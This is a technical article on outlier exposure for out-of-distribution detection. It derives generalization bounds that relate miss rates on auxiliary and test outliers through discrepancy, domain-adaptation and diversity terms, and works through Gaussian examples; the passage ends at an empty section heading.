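# Generalization bounds for outlier exposure when auxiliary and test outliers differ

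## Outlier exposure and the problem of unseen outliers

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising kinds of input that were absent from a machine-learning model's training data. An image classifier with ten labels will assign one of them to any image, including an X-ray or a blank wall, often with high confidence. A detector guards against this by either accepting an input or flagging it as an outlier, for instance for human review. Outlier exposure is one way to train a detector. Developers collect a large set of images that belong to none of the ten classes and train the model to make low-confidence predictions on them. They hope that it will also have low confidence on kinds of outlier they did not collect. How much can be proved about the model's behaviour on these unseen outliers depends on how they relate to the collected ones.

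Outlier exposure involves three sources of data. The in-distribution (ID) data, with distribution $P_I$, are the images that the classifier is meant to handle, for example CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. The auxiliary outliers, with distribution $P_A$, are those available during training. In this example, they come from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge and varied collection from the web. The test outliers, here photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset, arrive after deployment, and their distribution $P_O$ is unknown during training.

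The auxiliary set sometimes represents the test outliers poorly. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of detecting defects in industrial machines from their sound. Recordings of healthy machines are plentiful, but defects are rare, so it is hard to collect diverse recordings of defective machines.

### The training objective

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, gave the method its name and its usual form. Earlier researchers had trained classifiers to be unconfident on synthetic outliers; Hendrycks and his co-authors found that real and diverse images worked better. For a classifier $f$ with $k$ classes, where $f_c(x)$ is the probability it gives to class $c$, they minimised

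$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_I}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big]\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim P_A}\Big[-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k}\log f_c(x')\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on ID data. The second is the outlier loss, weighted by $\lambda$ (0.5 in the image experiments). The outlier loss is smallest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over all classes. With ten classes, the minimum is $\log 10 \approx 2.30$. An output of 0.91 on one class and 0.01 on each of the other nine gives a loss of 4.15, so training pushes confident outputs on auxiliary outliers towards an even spread.

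*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) still starts from the same two-term objective. In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) keep both terms but change the target for the outliers. They argue that a target spread evenly across the classes ignores the fact that a school bus resembles a truck more than a cat.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

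Turning the trained classifier into a detector requires a score $s(x)$ that measures how much an input $x$ looks like ID data. The simplest score is the largest class probability, $\max_c f_c(x)$. The detector accepts $x$ when $s(x)$ reaches a threshold $\tau$ and flags it otherwise. The false-alarm rate is the share of ID data that it flags, and the miss rate is the share of outliers that it accepts. Raising $\tau$ lowers the miss rate but raises the false-alarm rate.

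The two most common metrics are FPR95 and AUROC. FPR95 is the fraction of outliers accepted as ID at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID data. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random outlier, so random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

The meaning of "false positive rate" (FPR) depends on which class counts as positive. In the convention just given, the positive class is ID, so a false positive is an outlier accepted as ID. Hendrycks and colleagues count outliers as positive, much as a medical test counts disease as positive, so their FPR95 is the fraction of ID data wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the outliers. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) points this out and gives that quantity a different name. In *Beyond AUROC & co.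 for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) found both conventions in use, and some papers that never state which one they follow.

The two conventions can give very different values for the same detector. Suppose a detector scores 90 of 100 ID images at 0.9, the other ten at 0.3, and every outlier at 0.5. Its AUROC is 90%. Accepting 95% of the ID images requires lowering the threshold to 0.3, which also accepts every outlier, so FPR95 is 100%. Under the reversed convention, a threshold just above 0.5 catches all the outliers and flags ten ID images, so the value reported as FPR95 is 10%.

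Outlier exposure works well on average. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and house numbers as the outliers, Hendrycks and colleagues used it to cut the false-alarm rate from 28.8% to 4.8% at the threshold that catches 95% of the house numbers. Shen and colleagues measured the share of outliers missed when 95% of normal inputs are accepted, averaged over several outlier datasets. On CIFAR-10, this was 52.21% for the plain softmax score and 13.76% after outlier exposure. On ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes, the improvement was smaller, from 75.23% to 61.94%.

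The results behind these averages vary widely with the test outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues also fine-tuned a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, using a broad set of ImageNet pictures as auxiliary outliers. At the threshold that catches 95% of the outliers, fine-tuning cut the false-alarm rate against house numbers from 19.9% to 0.0%, but the rate against photographs of 69 further kinds of scene went from 87.3% to 87.5%. Only the test outliers differed between the two comparisons. In *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), outlier exposure even did slightly worse than the plain softmax score on the group of test outliers far from a 200-class subset of ImageNet (AUROC 89.02% against 90.13%).

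### Bounds when training and test data share a distribution

Learning theory's standard guarantee about performance on new data is a generalization bound. The hypothesis class $H$ is the set of detectors that the learner may choose from; for a neural network, this is roughly all settings of its weights. For a detector $h$ in $H$, let $\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(h)$ be the fraction of $n$ training examples it gets wrong and $\mathrm{err}(h)$ its probability of a mistake on a fresh example from the same distribution. Under the bound, $\mathrm{err}(h)$ is at most $\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(h)$ plus a complexity term.

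For a finite class the derivation takes a few lines. With $h$ fixed in advance, its mistakes on $n$ independent examples behave like $n$ tosses of a coin with bias $\mathrm{err}(h)$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, says that the observed share falls short of the true one by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The learner, however, picks $h$ after looking at the data, so the promise has to hold for every member of $H$ at once. Adding up the failure probabilities gives at most $|H|e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $h$ in $H$,

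$$\mathrm{err}(h)\;\le\;\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With a million detectors, 10,000 examples and $\delta = 5\%$, the last term is 2.9 percentage points. It shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size, so quadrupling the number of examples halves it.

Neural networks form an infinite class, so the bound needs another measure of richness in place of $\ln|H|$. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label as accepted or flagged in every possible combination. It is 1 for cut-offs on a single fixed score and very large for big networks. Rademacher complexity measures how well the best detector in the class can match random coin-flip labels on a sample, averaged over the flips. A class that can match any random labels can fit its training data without having learned anything. For a fixed class of finite VC dimension,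 both measures again give a term that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

This reasoning assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) make the point in terms of risk, the average loss, in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*. Error on a large sample approaches error on the distribution that produced the sample, but if the test distribution is different, the sample error no longer reflects the test error.

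### Where the argument stops

Outlier exposure draws on two samples, $n$ ID images and $m$ auxiliary outliers, and the argument applies to each. Write $\mathrm{FA}(h)$ for the false-alarm rate on $P_I$, and $M_A(h)$ and $M_O(h)$ for the miss rates on $P_A$ and $P_O$. Hats mark the same rates on the training samples, and $\varepsilon_n$ and $\varepsilon_m$ are the complexity terms. With high probability,

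$$\mathrm{FA}(h)\le\widehat{\mathrm{FA}}(h)+\varepsilon_n,\qquad M_A(h)\le\widehat{M}_A(h)+\varepsilon_m .$$

The first promise also holds in practice, since developers can set the threshold on held-out ID images and measure the false-alarm rate directly. It holds whatever the outliers look like, as long as the ID distribution doesn't change.

The second concerns misses, while the training objective contains a smooth loss, but bringing that loss close to its minimum on auxiliary outliers also limits how many of them are missed. With ten classes, any output that gives some class a probability of 0.5 or more has an outlier loss at least 0.368 above the minimum. If the average loss on the auxiliary images is only 0.02 above the minimum, at most $0.02/0.368$, or about 5.4%, of them can reach a confidence of 0.5, so the miss rate on those images at a threshold of 0.5 is no higher than that.

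For test outliers there is no third sample to work with. The most that the argument delivers is

$$M_O(h)\;\le\;\widehat{M}_A(h)+\varepsilon_m+\underbrace{\big(M_O(h)-M_A(h)\big)}_{\text{gap}} .$$

This follows from adding the gap to both sides of the bound on $M_A(h)$, and on its own it is little more than a restatement of that bound. More auxiliary images from the same source shrink $\varepsilon_m$ but give no information about the gap, because the gap involves a distribution not used in training.

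A detector can separate ID data from auxiliary outliers perfectly and still miss every test outlier. Suppose ID data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, auxiliary outliers lie between 2 and 3, and test outliers lie between −2 and −1. One detector accepts every point below 1.5 as ID, and another accepts only points between 0 and 1.5. Both accept all ID data and reject all auxiliary outliers, however large the samples. The first misses every test outlier while the second catches them all, but the training data provide no basis for choosing the second.

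Something close to this happens with images. Hendrycks and colleagues tried using noise-distorted images as auxiliary outliers, but the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new outliers. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers in an extra outlier class. (An extra class differs from the even spread but relies on auxiliary outliers in the same way.) The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, and failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) warns that when auxiliary outliers come from a different dataset than the ID data, a model tends to overfit to the differences between the two datasets,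 which doesn't help it detect outliers that share the look of the ID data.

The gap is also easy to hide by accident. It nearly disappears if the auxiliary and test outliers come from the same categories, and the experiment then measures ordinary supervised classification. Zhang and colleagues admit that the first version of their benchmark had this overlap, and they now require disjoint categories.

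Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive a bound for standard outlier exposure that has the same structure but applies to average losses. The bound has terms that shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{m}$, and a term for the distance between $P_A$ and $P_O$ that does not shrink with more training data.

So a useful theorem has to replace the gap with something that is known or that one can defend as an assumption, and the replacement has to be small. A bound is vacuous when a trivial detector already satisfies it. "The miss rate is at most 100%" is the plainest case, but the bar is really a little lower. A detector that ignores its input and flags 5% of everything at random has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 95%, so at that false-alarm rate any bound of 95% or more is empty. Suppose the miss rate on the auxiliary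 sample is 2% and the complexity term is 3%. If the gap is at most 10%, the detector misses at most 15% of test outliers, which is worth knowing. If the best available limit on the gap is 90%, the sum is 95% and the theorem is correct but useless. (Large networks can cause the same failure through $\varepsilon_m$ alone, since classical complexity terms for them can exceed 100% at realistic sample sizes.)

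Getting below that level requires an assumption relating $P_O$ to $P_A$. The assumption may limit their discrepancy, a distance that counts only differences that some detector in $H$ can pick up. Or it may require coverage, meaning that auxiliary outliers occur often enough in the regions where test outliers lie or where the decisions about them are made.

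## Bounding misses by a discrepancy that detectors can see

The idea of a discrepancy comes from domain adaptation theory, in which a model learns from labelled data from one distribution, the source, and is then used on data from another, the target. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter trained on current users' email and then used for a new user, who receives a different mix of messages. In outlier exposure, the source is the training mixture of ID data and auxiliary outliers, and the target is the mixture of ID data and test outliers that arrives after deployment.

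### The domain-adaptation bound

Let $S$ be the source distribution and $T$ the target distribution. The correct rule $f$ labels ID data "accept" and outliers "flag". Write $\mathrm{err}_S(h,h')$ for the probability that two rules $h$ and $h'$ give different labels to an input from $S$, and $\mathrm{err}_S(h)$ for $\mathrm{err}_S(h,f)$, the ordinary error of $h$. With the same notation for $T$, Ben-David and colleagues proved that every $h$ in the class $H$ satisfies

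$$\mathrm{err}_T(h)\;\le\;\mathrm{err}_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)+\lambda .$$

The source error $\mathrm{err}_S(h)$ is what training reduces. The term $d_{H\Delta H}$, the H-delta-H divergence, is

$$d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)=2\sup_{h,h'\in H}\big|\mathrm{err}_S(h,h')-\mathrm{err}_T(h,h')\big| .$$

The region where two detectors disagree may contain different shares of $S$ and $T$. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these shares for any pair of detectors in the class, so half of it lies between 0 and 1. If every detector in the class ignores colour, a change in colour adds nothing to the divergence, but it can increase total variation, an older distance that covers all possible regions. Ben-David and colleagues also define a simpler H-divergence, $d_H$, which instead uses the regions that single detectors flag.

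The last term is the combined error of the best single detector on both distributions:

$$\lambda=\min_{h\in H}\big[\mathrm{err}_S(h)+\mathrm{err}_T(h)\big].$$

The theorem would be false without $\lambda$. Suppose the source and target had identical inputs but opposite labels. The divergence would be 0, but a detector with no errors on the source would get every target input wrong. Here $\lambda$ is 1, because any detector is wrong on the target exactly where it is right on the source.

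The proof uses a triangle inequality for errors. Let $h^*$ be the detector that attains the minimum in $\lambda$. If $h$ is wrong about an input, then either $h^*$ is wrong about it too or the two disagree, so

$$\mathrm{err}_T(h)\le \mathrm{err}_T(h^*)+\mathrm{err}_T(h,h^*).$$

Both $h$ and $h^*$ belong to $H$, so by the definition of the divergence their rate of disagreement changes by at most $\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)$ between target and source:

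$$\mathrm{err}_T(h,h^*)\le \mathrm{err}_S(h,h^*)+\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}(S,T).$$

If $h$ and $h^*$ disagree on a source input, one of them must be wrong, so $\mathrm{err}_S(h,h^*)\le \mathrm{err}_S(h)+\mathrm{err}_S(h^*)$. Substituting the last two inequalities into the first gives an upper bound that is the sum of $\mathrm{err}_S(h)$, half the divergence, and $\lambda=\mathrm{err}_S(h^*)+\mathrm{err}_T(h^*)$.

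Estimating $\lambda$ requires labelled target data. Ben-David and colleagues concede that anyone with enough of that data to estimate $\lambda$ would have no need to adapt a source classifier. They ignored the term in their experiments, where they trained sentiment classifiers on Amazon reviews of one kind of product and tested them on reviews of clothing. More distant products gave higher error, as the theory predicts. But the estimated distances were of little use for bounding the error. For books and DVDs, the distance alone was well above one half, the error rate of random guessing.

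Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended the argument to losses other than a count of mistakes. They measure the difference between two hypotheses with an average loss $L$, and define the discrepancy as the largest change in that average between the two distributions, over all pairs of hypotheses in the class. When $L$ counts mistakes, the discrepancy equals half the H-delta-H divergence. The loss must be symmetric and obey the triangle inequality, and the logarithmic outlier loss of outlier exposure has neither property. Their bound also replaces $\lambda$ with the lowest target error in the class and the disagreement between the best source hypothesis and the best target hypothesis. Neither bound is always smaller. If the class contains the correct labelling rule, the $\lambda$ term vanishes, and source and target error differ by at most the discrepancy.

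### Every outlier has the same correct label

Outlier exposure has more structure than general domain adaptation. The ID distribution is the same in training and after deployment. Suppose that ID data also make up the same share $k$ of both mixtures, so that $S=kP_I+(1-k)P_A$ and $T=kP_I+(1-k)P_O$. Then for any region $B$,

$$S(B)-T(B)=(1-k)\big[P_A(B)-P_O(B)\big].$$

The ID data contribute equally to both sides and cancel, so only the difference between the two outlier distributions remains.

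Fang, Lu and colleagues (2021) used this cancellation in *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning*, which studies classifiers that must recognise classes absent from training. In their theorem, the source and target risks differ by at most the outlier share times the sum of two terms. The first is a discrepancy between the two outlier distributions. The second, $\Lambda$, has the form of $\lambda$ but counts only errors on outliers, so it is zero whenever the hypothesis class contains a detector that flags everything.

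A more direct argument avoids $\lambda$ and $\Lambda$ altogether. The only mistake a detector can make on an outlier is to accept it, so the gap from the previous section is a difference between two acceptance rates:

$$M_O(h)-M_A(h)=P_O(h\text{ accepts})-P_A(h\text{ accepts}).$$

Nobody knows before training which $h$ the learner will choose, so the bound uses the largest difference in the class:

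$$\mathrm{disc}_H(P_A,P_O)=\sup_{h'\in H}\big|P_O(h'\text{ accepts})-P_A(h'\text{ accepts})\big| .$$

Since $h$ is one of the detectors in that supremum,

$$M_O(h)\;\le\;M_A(h)+\mathrm{disc}_H(P_A,P_O)\qquad\text{for every }h\in H .$$

This discrepancy is half the H-divergence of Ben-David and colleagues. Their general proof goes through $h^*$ because the correct rule $f$ may lie outside the class, and the region where $h$ differs from $f$ may then not be one that the class can represent. On outliers alone, $h^*$ is unnecessary because that region is the set of inputs that $h$ accepts. The same reasoning works for the average outlier loss, including the logarithmic one, as long as the largest difference is finite, and the loss need not be symmetric or satisfy a triangle inequality.

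The bound covers only misses, and a detector that flags everything has none, so the bound is useful only alongside a cap on false alarms. In *Tight Rates in Supervised Outlier Transfer Learning*, Kalan and Kpotufe (2023) use this setup, called Neyman-Pearson classification, where the goal is the lowest miss rate among detectors whose false-alarm rate stays below a chosen level.

### The bound in numbers

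Suppose each input is a single number. ID data follow $N(0,1)$, the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Auxiliary outliers follow $N(4,1)$, and test outliers follow $N(2.5,1)$, so the test outliers lie closer to the ID data than the auxiliary outliers do. The class contains the detectors that flag every $x$ above some threshold $t$.

At $t=1.645$ the detector flags 5% of ID data. *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) gives a formula for comparing detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate when scores follow bell curves. Here it gives a miss rate of $\Phi(1.645-\mu)$ for outliers with mean $\mu$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. The auxiliary miss rate is $\Phi(-2.355)$, or 0.9%, and the true test miss rate is $\Phi(-0.855)$, or 19.6%.

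The discrepancy is the largest difference, over all thresholds $t$, between the acceptance rates on test and auxiliary outliers. The difference is $\Phi(t-2.5)-\Phi(t-4)$, which is largest halfway between the two means, at $t=3.25$, where it equals $0.773-0.227\approx0.547$. The bound on the test miss rate is therefore 0.9% plus 54.7%, or about 56%.

That is below the 95% miss rate of a detector that flags 5% of inputs at random, so the bound is not vacuous, but it is almost three times the true miss rate. The bound is loose because the supremum includes thresholds that nobody would use. At $t=3.25$ the detector flags only 0.06% of ID data and misses 77% of test outliers. A developer who commits in advance to a false-alarm rate between 1% and 5% can restrict the supremum to thresholds from 1.645 to 2.326, which lowers the discrepancy to 0.384 and the bound to 39%. Using only the threshold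 1.645 would make the bound exact, but only because the discrepancy would then equal the unknown gap.

The general bound is looser here than the direct bound with the full class, which limits the test miss rate to 56%. With equal parts of ID data and outliers in both mixtures, the source error is 3.0%, half the H-delta-H divergence is 27.3% and $\lambda$ is 14.9%, so the target error is at most 45.2%. The target error is the average of the false-alarm rate (5%) and the test miss rate, so the miss rate is at most 85%. The whole difference between the two limits comes from $\lambda$. The version by Mansour and colleagues limits the target error to 54%, which corresponds to a miss rate above 100%. Fang and colleagues hold the detector $h$ fixed and vary only the detector they compare it with. For $t=1.645$ this gives a discrepancy of 0.36, and $\Lambda$ is zero because a low enough threshold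 flags everything. Their bound then limits the miss rate to 37%, which is tighter than the direct bound with the full class.

A large discrepancy does not mean that the auxiliary outliers were a bad choice. As Kalan and Kpotufe point out, when all three distributions are bell curves of equal width and both groups of outliers lie on the same side of the ID data, the best detector at a given false-alarm rate is the same for both groups. In the example it flags $x>1.645$ either way. The detector misses 19.6% of test outliers because they overlap with ID data, and training on the test outliers themselves would not improve on that at a 5% false-alarm rate. (If the test outliers had a different spread, the best detectors could differ.)

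### Finite samples and unequal shares

Developers measure miss rates on samples, so the complexity term $\varepsilon_m$ returns:

$$M_O(h)\le\widehat M_A(h)+\varepsilon_m+\mathrm{disc}_H(P_A,P_O).$$

For thresholds on one fixed score, $\varepsilon_m$ and its counterpart for false alarms, $\varepsilon_n$, are small. Ye and colleagues use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality with Massart's constant. With probability at least $1-\delta$, simultaneously for all thresholds, the share of $m$ sampled scores below the threshold differs from the true share by at most $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2m)}$. With 10,000 ID inputs, 10,000 auxiliary outliers and a 2.5% chance of failure for each sample, $\varepsilon_n$ and $\varepsilon_m$ are both 1.5 percentage points, and the bounds on misses and false alarms both hold with probability at least 95%. In the example, an observed auxiliary miss rate of 0.9%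 would give a bound of about 57%, and an unlimited supply of auxiliary outliers would only bring it back to 56%.

If $H$ contains every setting of a network's weights, both the complexity terms and the discrepancy can be far larger. Developers can partly avoid this by training the network on some of the data and holding out the rest. The score is fixed after training, so the relevant class is only the set of thresholds on that score. The discrepancy is then the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest vertical distance between the cumulative distributions of the auxiliary and test outliers' scores. Estimating it still requires a sample of test outliers.

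The cancellation of the ID part relied on equal ID shares, which is unrealistic. Half of a training batch may be outliers, while a deployed system may see one in a hundred or fewer. Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, therefore write the mixtures with separate ID shares, $k_{\text{train}}$ and $k_{\text{test}}$, and treat the latter as unknown. Expanding the two errors and collecting terms gives

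$$\mathrm{err}_T(h)-\mathrm{err}_S(h)=(1-k_{\text{test}})\big[M_O(h)-M_A(h)\big]+(k_{\text{test}}-k_{\text{train}})\big[\mathrm{FA}(h)-M_A(h)\big].$$

The new term on the right is not a problem in itself, since developers can measure both $\mathrm{FA}$ and $M_A$. In the running example with $k_{\text{train}}=0.5$ and $k_{\text{test}}=0.99$, it adds 2.0 percentage points. The target error is then 5.1%, which looks reassuring only because outliers are so rare, and the detector still misses 19.6% of them.

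Unequal shares have a larger effect on the H-delta-H divergence. Even if the test and auxiliary outliers had exactly the same distribution, the two mixtures would differ because one contains more ID data. Half the divergence would be $0.49\times 0.954$, or about 47 percentage points, where 0.954 is the largest difference between the probabilities that $N(0,1)$ and $N(4,1)$ assign to a region where two thresholds disagree. So the penalty grows with how well the class can separate ID data from outliers, which is what a detector needs to do. The direct bound on $M_O$ avoids this problem because it doesn't mix ID data with outliers.

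### Outliers on the other side

If the test outliers instead follow $N(-4,1)$, they are as far from the ID data as the auxiliary outliers, but in the opposite direction. The detector that flags $x>1.645$ accepts practically all of them, so its miss rate is close to 100%. The discrepancy for one-sided thresholds is attained at $t=0$ and equals $\Phi(4)-\Phi(-4)$, or about 0.9999. The bound therefore exceeds 100%, but this time it isn't too pessimistic.

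The discrepancy depends on the class of detectors as well as the data. Suppose the detectors instead flag $x$ when $|x| > t$. At $t=1.96$ the false-alarm rate is again 5%. By symmetry, each detector in this class accepts equal shares of $N(4,1)$ and $N(-4,1)$, so the discrepancy is 0. The detector with $t=1.96$ misses 2.1% of the outliers from each distribution, and the bound is also 2.1%.

| Detector (5% false alarms) | Test outliers | Auxiliary miss rate | Discrepancy of the class | Bound on test miss rate | True test miss rate |
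|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flags $x>1.645$ | $N(2.5,1)$ | 0.9% | 0.547 | 56% | 19.6% |
| flags $x>1.645$ | $N(-4,1)$ | 0.9% | 0.9999 | above 100% | almost 100% |
| flags $\lvert x\rvert>1.96$ | $N(2.5,1)$ | 2.1% | 0.547 | 57% | 29.5% |
| flags $\lvert x\rvert>1.96$ | $N(-4,1)$ | 2.1% | 0 | 2.1% | 2.1% |

Half of the two-sided detector's false alarms are on the left, where no auxiliary outliers lie, so it misses 29.5% of outliers from $N(2.5,1)$, compared with 19.6% for the one-sided detector. Whether its protection is worth the extra misses depends on where the test outliers are. A developer who compared the two detectors on auxiliary outliers would choose the one-sided detector, since it misses 0.9% of them rather than 2.1%.

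Putting both kinds of detector into one class doesn't help either. The discrepancy is a supremum, so it stays near 1 if the class contains even a single one-sided threshold, although the learner may choose a two-sided one. This is a serious weakness for classes as rich as neural networks. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call a small discrepancy an overly strong condition, because the discrepancy can reach its maximum when the distributions differ only in something irrelevant, such as the colour of one pixel.

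Ye and colleagues found a real counterpart of the one-sided detector when they compared models trained on normal data alone with models also trained on one class of labelled anomalies. On a dataset of radio-spectrum misuse, training on anomalies that resembled normal data raised the detection rate for that class and a similar one from almost zero to over 93%, but lowered the rate for two dissimilar classes by over 50%. When the training anomalies looked quite unlike normal data, detection of the other classes changed little. So training on poorly chosen auxiliary outliers can make a detector worse at detecting some test outliers than training on none.

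The two-sided class worked because someone chose it in advance. More varied auxiliary outliers can lead the learner to the same choice. If half of them came from $N(4,1)$ and half from $N(-4,1)$, the one-sided detector would miss about 50% of the auxiliary outliers and the two-sided one still only 2.1%, so training would favour the two-sided detector. *RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this in any number of dimensions. ID data cluster around the origin, and test outliers cluster around an unknown point at distance $\alpha$ from it. If the auxiliary outliers form a single cluster, the best detector for the training data is a flat boundary between that cluster and the origin. When the test outliers lie on the opposite side, this detector misses them all, so its error is 50% on an equal mix of ID data and outliers. If the auxiliary outliers instead surround the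 origin evenly at distance $\alpha$, the best detector is a sphere of radius $\alpha/2$, and its worst-case error is 0. The result assumes that the clusters have almost no spread and that the auxiliary outliers lie at the same distance as the test outliers.

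## The diversity bound and what it assumes

The result by Mirzaei and colleagues on outliers that surround the ID data holds for one arrangement of clusters. Yao and colleagues aim for a more general result. They bound the test error of any detector trained with outlier exposure, and argue that a more diverse auxiliary set never raises the bound. Their shift term also eases a weakness of the discrepancy, which covers every detector in the class, even those that training would immediately rule out, by including only detectors that fit the training distribution as well as possible.

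### The terms of the bound

As before, $S$ is the training mixture and $T$ the test mixture. Let $H^*_A$ be the set of detectors in $H$ with the lowest error on $S$, and $H^*_O$ the set with the lowest error on $T$. Pick a detector $h^*_A$ from the first set and $h^*_O$ from the second. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over $M$ training examples, Theorem 1 gives

$$\mathrm{err}_T(h)\le\underbrace{\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_S(h)}_{\text{empirical}}+\underbrace{\varepsilon(h,h^*_A)}_{\text{reducible}}+\underbrace{\sup_{g\in H^*_A}\mathrm{err}_T(g,h^*_O)}_{\text{distribution shift}}+\underbrace{R_M(H)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2M}}}_{\text{complexity}}+\beta .$$

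The empirical error counts both false alarms and misses. The reducible error compares $h$ with a detector that is ideal for the training distribution:

$$\varepsilon(h,h^*_A)=\int\big|p_S(x)-p_T(x)\big|\;\mathbf 1\big[h(x)\neq h^*_A(x)\big]\,dx,$$

where $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the densities of the two mixtures. Disagreements between $h$ and $h^*_A$ count only where training and test data differ in frequency. If $h$ is itself ideal on $S$, it can play the part of $h^*_A$, and the term is zero.

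The distribution shift error is the largest disagreement on test data between $h^*_O$ and any detector that is ideal on the training distribution, so it does not depend on $h$. The complexity term contains the Rademacher complexity $R_M(H)$. The term $\beta$ is four times the lowest test error in the class, so it is zero if the class contains the correct rule.

### How the proof works

The proof relies on the triangle inequality for errors, as the domain-adaptation bound does. A compact version starts by going from $h$ to the correct rule $f$ through the two ideal detectors:

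$$\mathrm{err}_T(h)\le\mathrm{err}_T(h,h^*_A)+\mathrm{err}_T(h^*_A,h^*_O)+\mathrm{err}_T(h^*_O).$$

The middle term is at most the distribution shift error, because $h^*_A$ is one of the detectors in the supremum. The first term is a disagreement on test data. Moving it to the training data costs at most the integral above:

$$\mathrm{err}_T(h,h^*_A)\le\mathrm{err}_S(h,h^*_A)+\varepsilon(h,h^*_A)\le\mathrm{err}_S(h)+\mathrm{err}_S(h^*_A)+\varepsilon(h,h^*_A).$$

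The standard bound for data from a single distribution then replaces $\mathrm{err}_S(h)$ with the empirical error plus the complexity term. The errors of the two ideal detectors remain in the bound, and both are zero when the class contains the correct rule.

A small example shows how much smaller the distribution shift error can be than the discrepancy. Suppose ID data lie between 0 and 1, and the auxiliary outliers are split evenly between two intervals, −2 to −1 and 2 to 3. The test outliers come from the same intervals, but 90% of them are in the left one. The class contains all one-sided thresholds and all detectors that accept a single interval. The detector that accepts everything below 1.5 accepts 90% of the test outliers and 50% of the auxiliary ones, so the discrepancy is 0.4. That detector misclassifies a quarter of a training mixture split evenly between ID data and auxiliary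 outliers, so it isn't in $H^*_A$. Every detector in $H^*_A$ rejects both groups of outliers, so the distribution shift error is zero.

### The shift term is the uncovered mass

Now let the class be rich enough to contain every possible detector, and let ID data and outliers occupy separate regions. A detector in $H^*_A$ then has to accept ID data and flag outliers in the region where auxiliary outliers occur. Elsewhere it can do anything. The worst such detector accepts every outlier outside that region, while $h^*_O$ flags them all. If $u$ is the uncovered mass, here the share of test outliers in places with no auxiliary outliers at all, then

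$$\sup_{g\in H^*_A}\mathrm{err}_T(g,h^*_O)=(1-k_{\text{test}})\,u .$$

When half of the test data are outliers and the auxiliary set covers none of them, the term is 0.5. A detector that accepts everything has the same error, so the bound is vacuous. The term falls to 0.1 when 20% of the outliers are uncovered, and to zero when all are covered. Dividing the bound by the outlier share $1-k_{\text{test}}$ gives a bound on the miss rate. If every other term is zero, the miss rate is at most $u$, meaning that the detector catches all covered outliers and may miss all the others.

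This guarantee is sensible, but it depends on $u$, which nobody can compute without knowing the test outliers. Later work still has a similar term. The error bound in *Generalized Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) has three main parts: the distance of the trained model from the true labels, its distance from a reference model with broad general knowledge, and the shift between training and test data. The last part measures the shift through the reference model, so a better reference model can make this term smaller but does not eliminate it.

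### Why more diverse outliers do not raise the bound

Yao and colleagues call one auxiliary set more diverse than another if it occupies a larger region that contains the other's region and still lies among the outliers. Theorem 2 relies on the fact that a detector that is ideal for the larger set is also ideal for the smaller one. Widening the set can therefore only remove detectors from $H^*_A$, so the supremum over $H^*_A$ cannot increase. The remaining terms do not increase either if training fits both sets equally well.

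Inclusion is a strict requirement, and many practical choices do not meet it. For example, a developer may have to choose between photographs of 100 dog breeds and photographs of 20 unrelated things, none of them dogs. Neither region contains the other, so the theorem does not rank them. Counting semantic groups, such as the classes in a labelled dataset, would favour the dog photographs, although the 20 unrelated things may well cover more of the test outliers.

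Theorem 2 also compares only upper bounds, so a more diverse auxiliary set can have a lower bound and still produce a detector with a higher error. Suppose that half of the test data are outliers, divided equally among textures, scenes and house numbers. With textures alone as auxiliary outliers, two thirds of the test outliers are uncovered and the shift term is 33%. Adding scenes lowers it to 17%. But a detector trained on textures might happen to flag scenes and house numbers as well, for an error of 0%, while one trained on both textures and scenes accepts the house numbers, for an error of 17%. Both errors are within their bounds.

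### Overlap with the ID data

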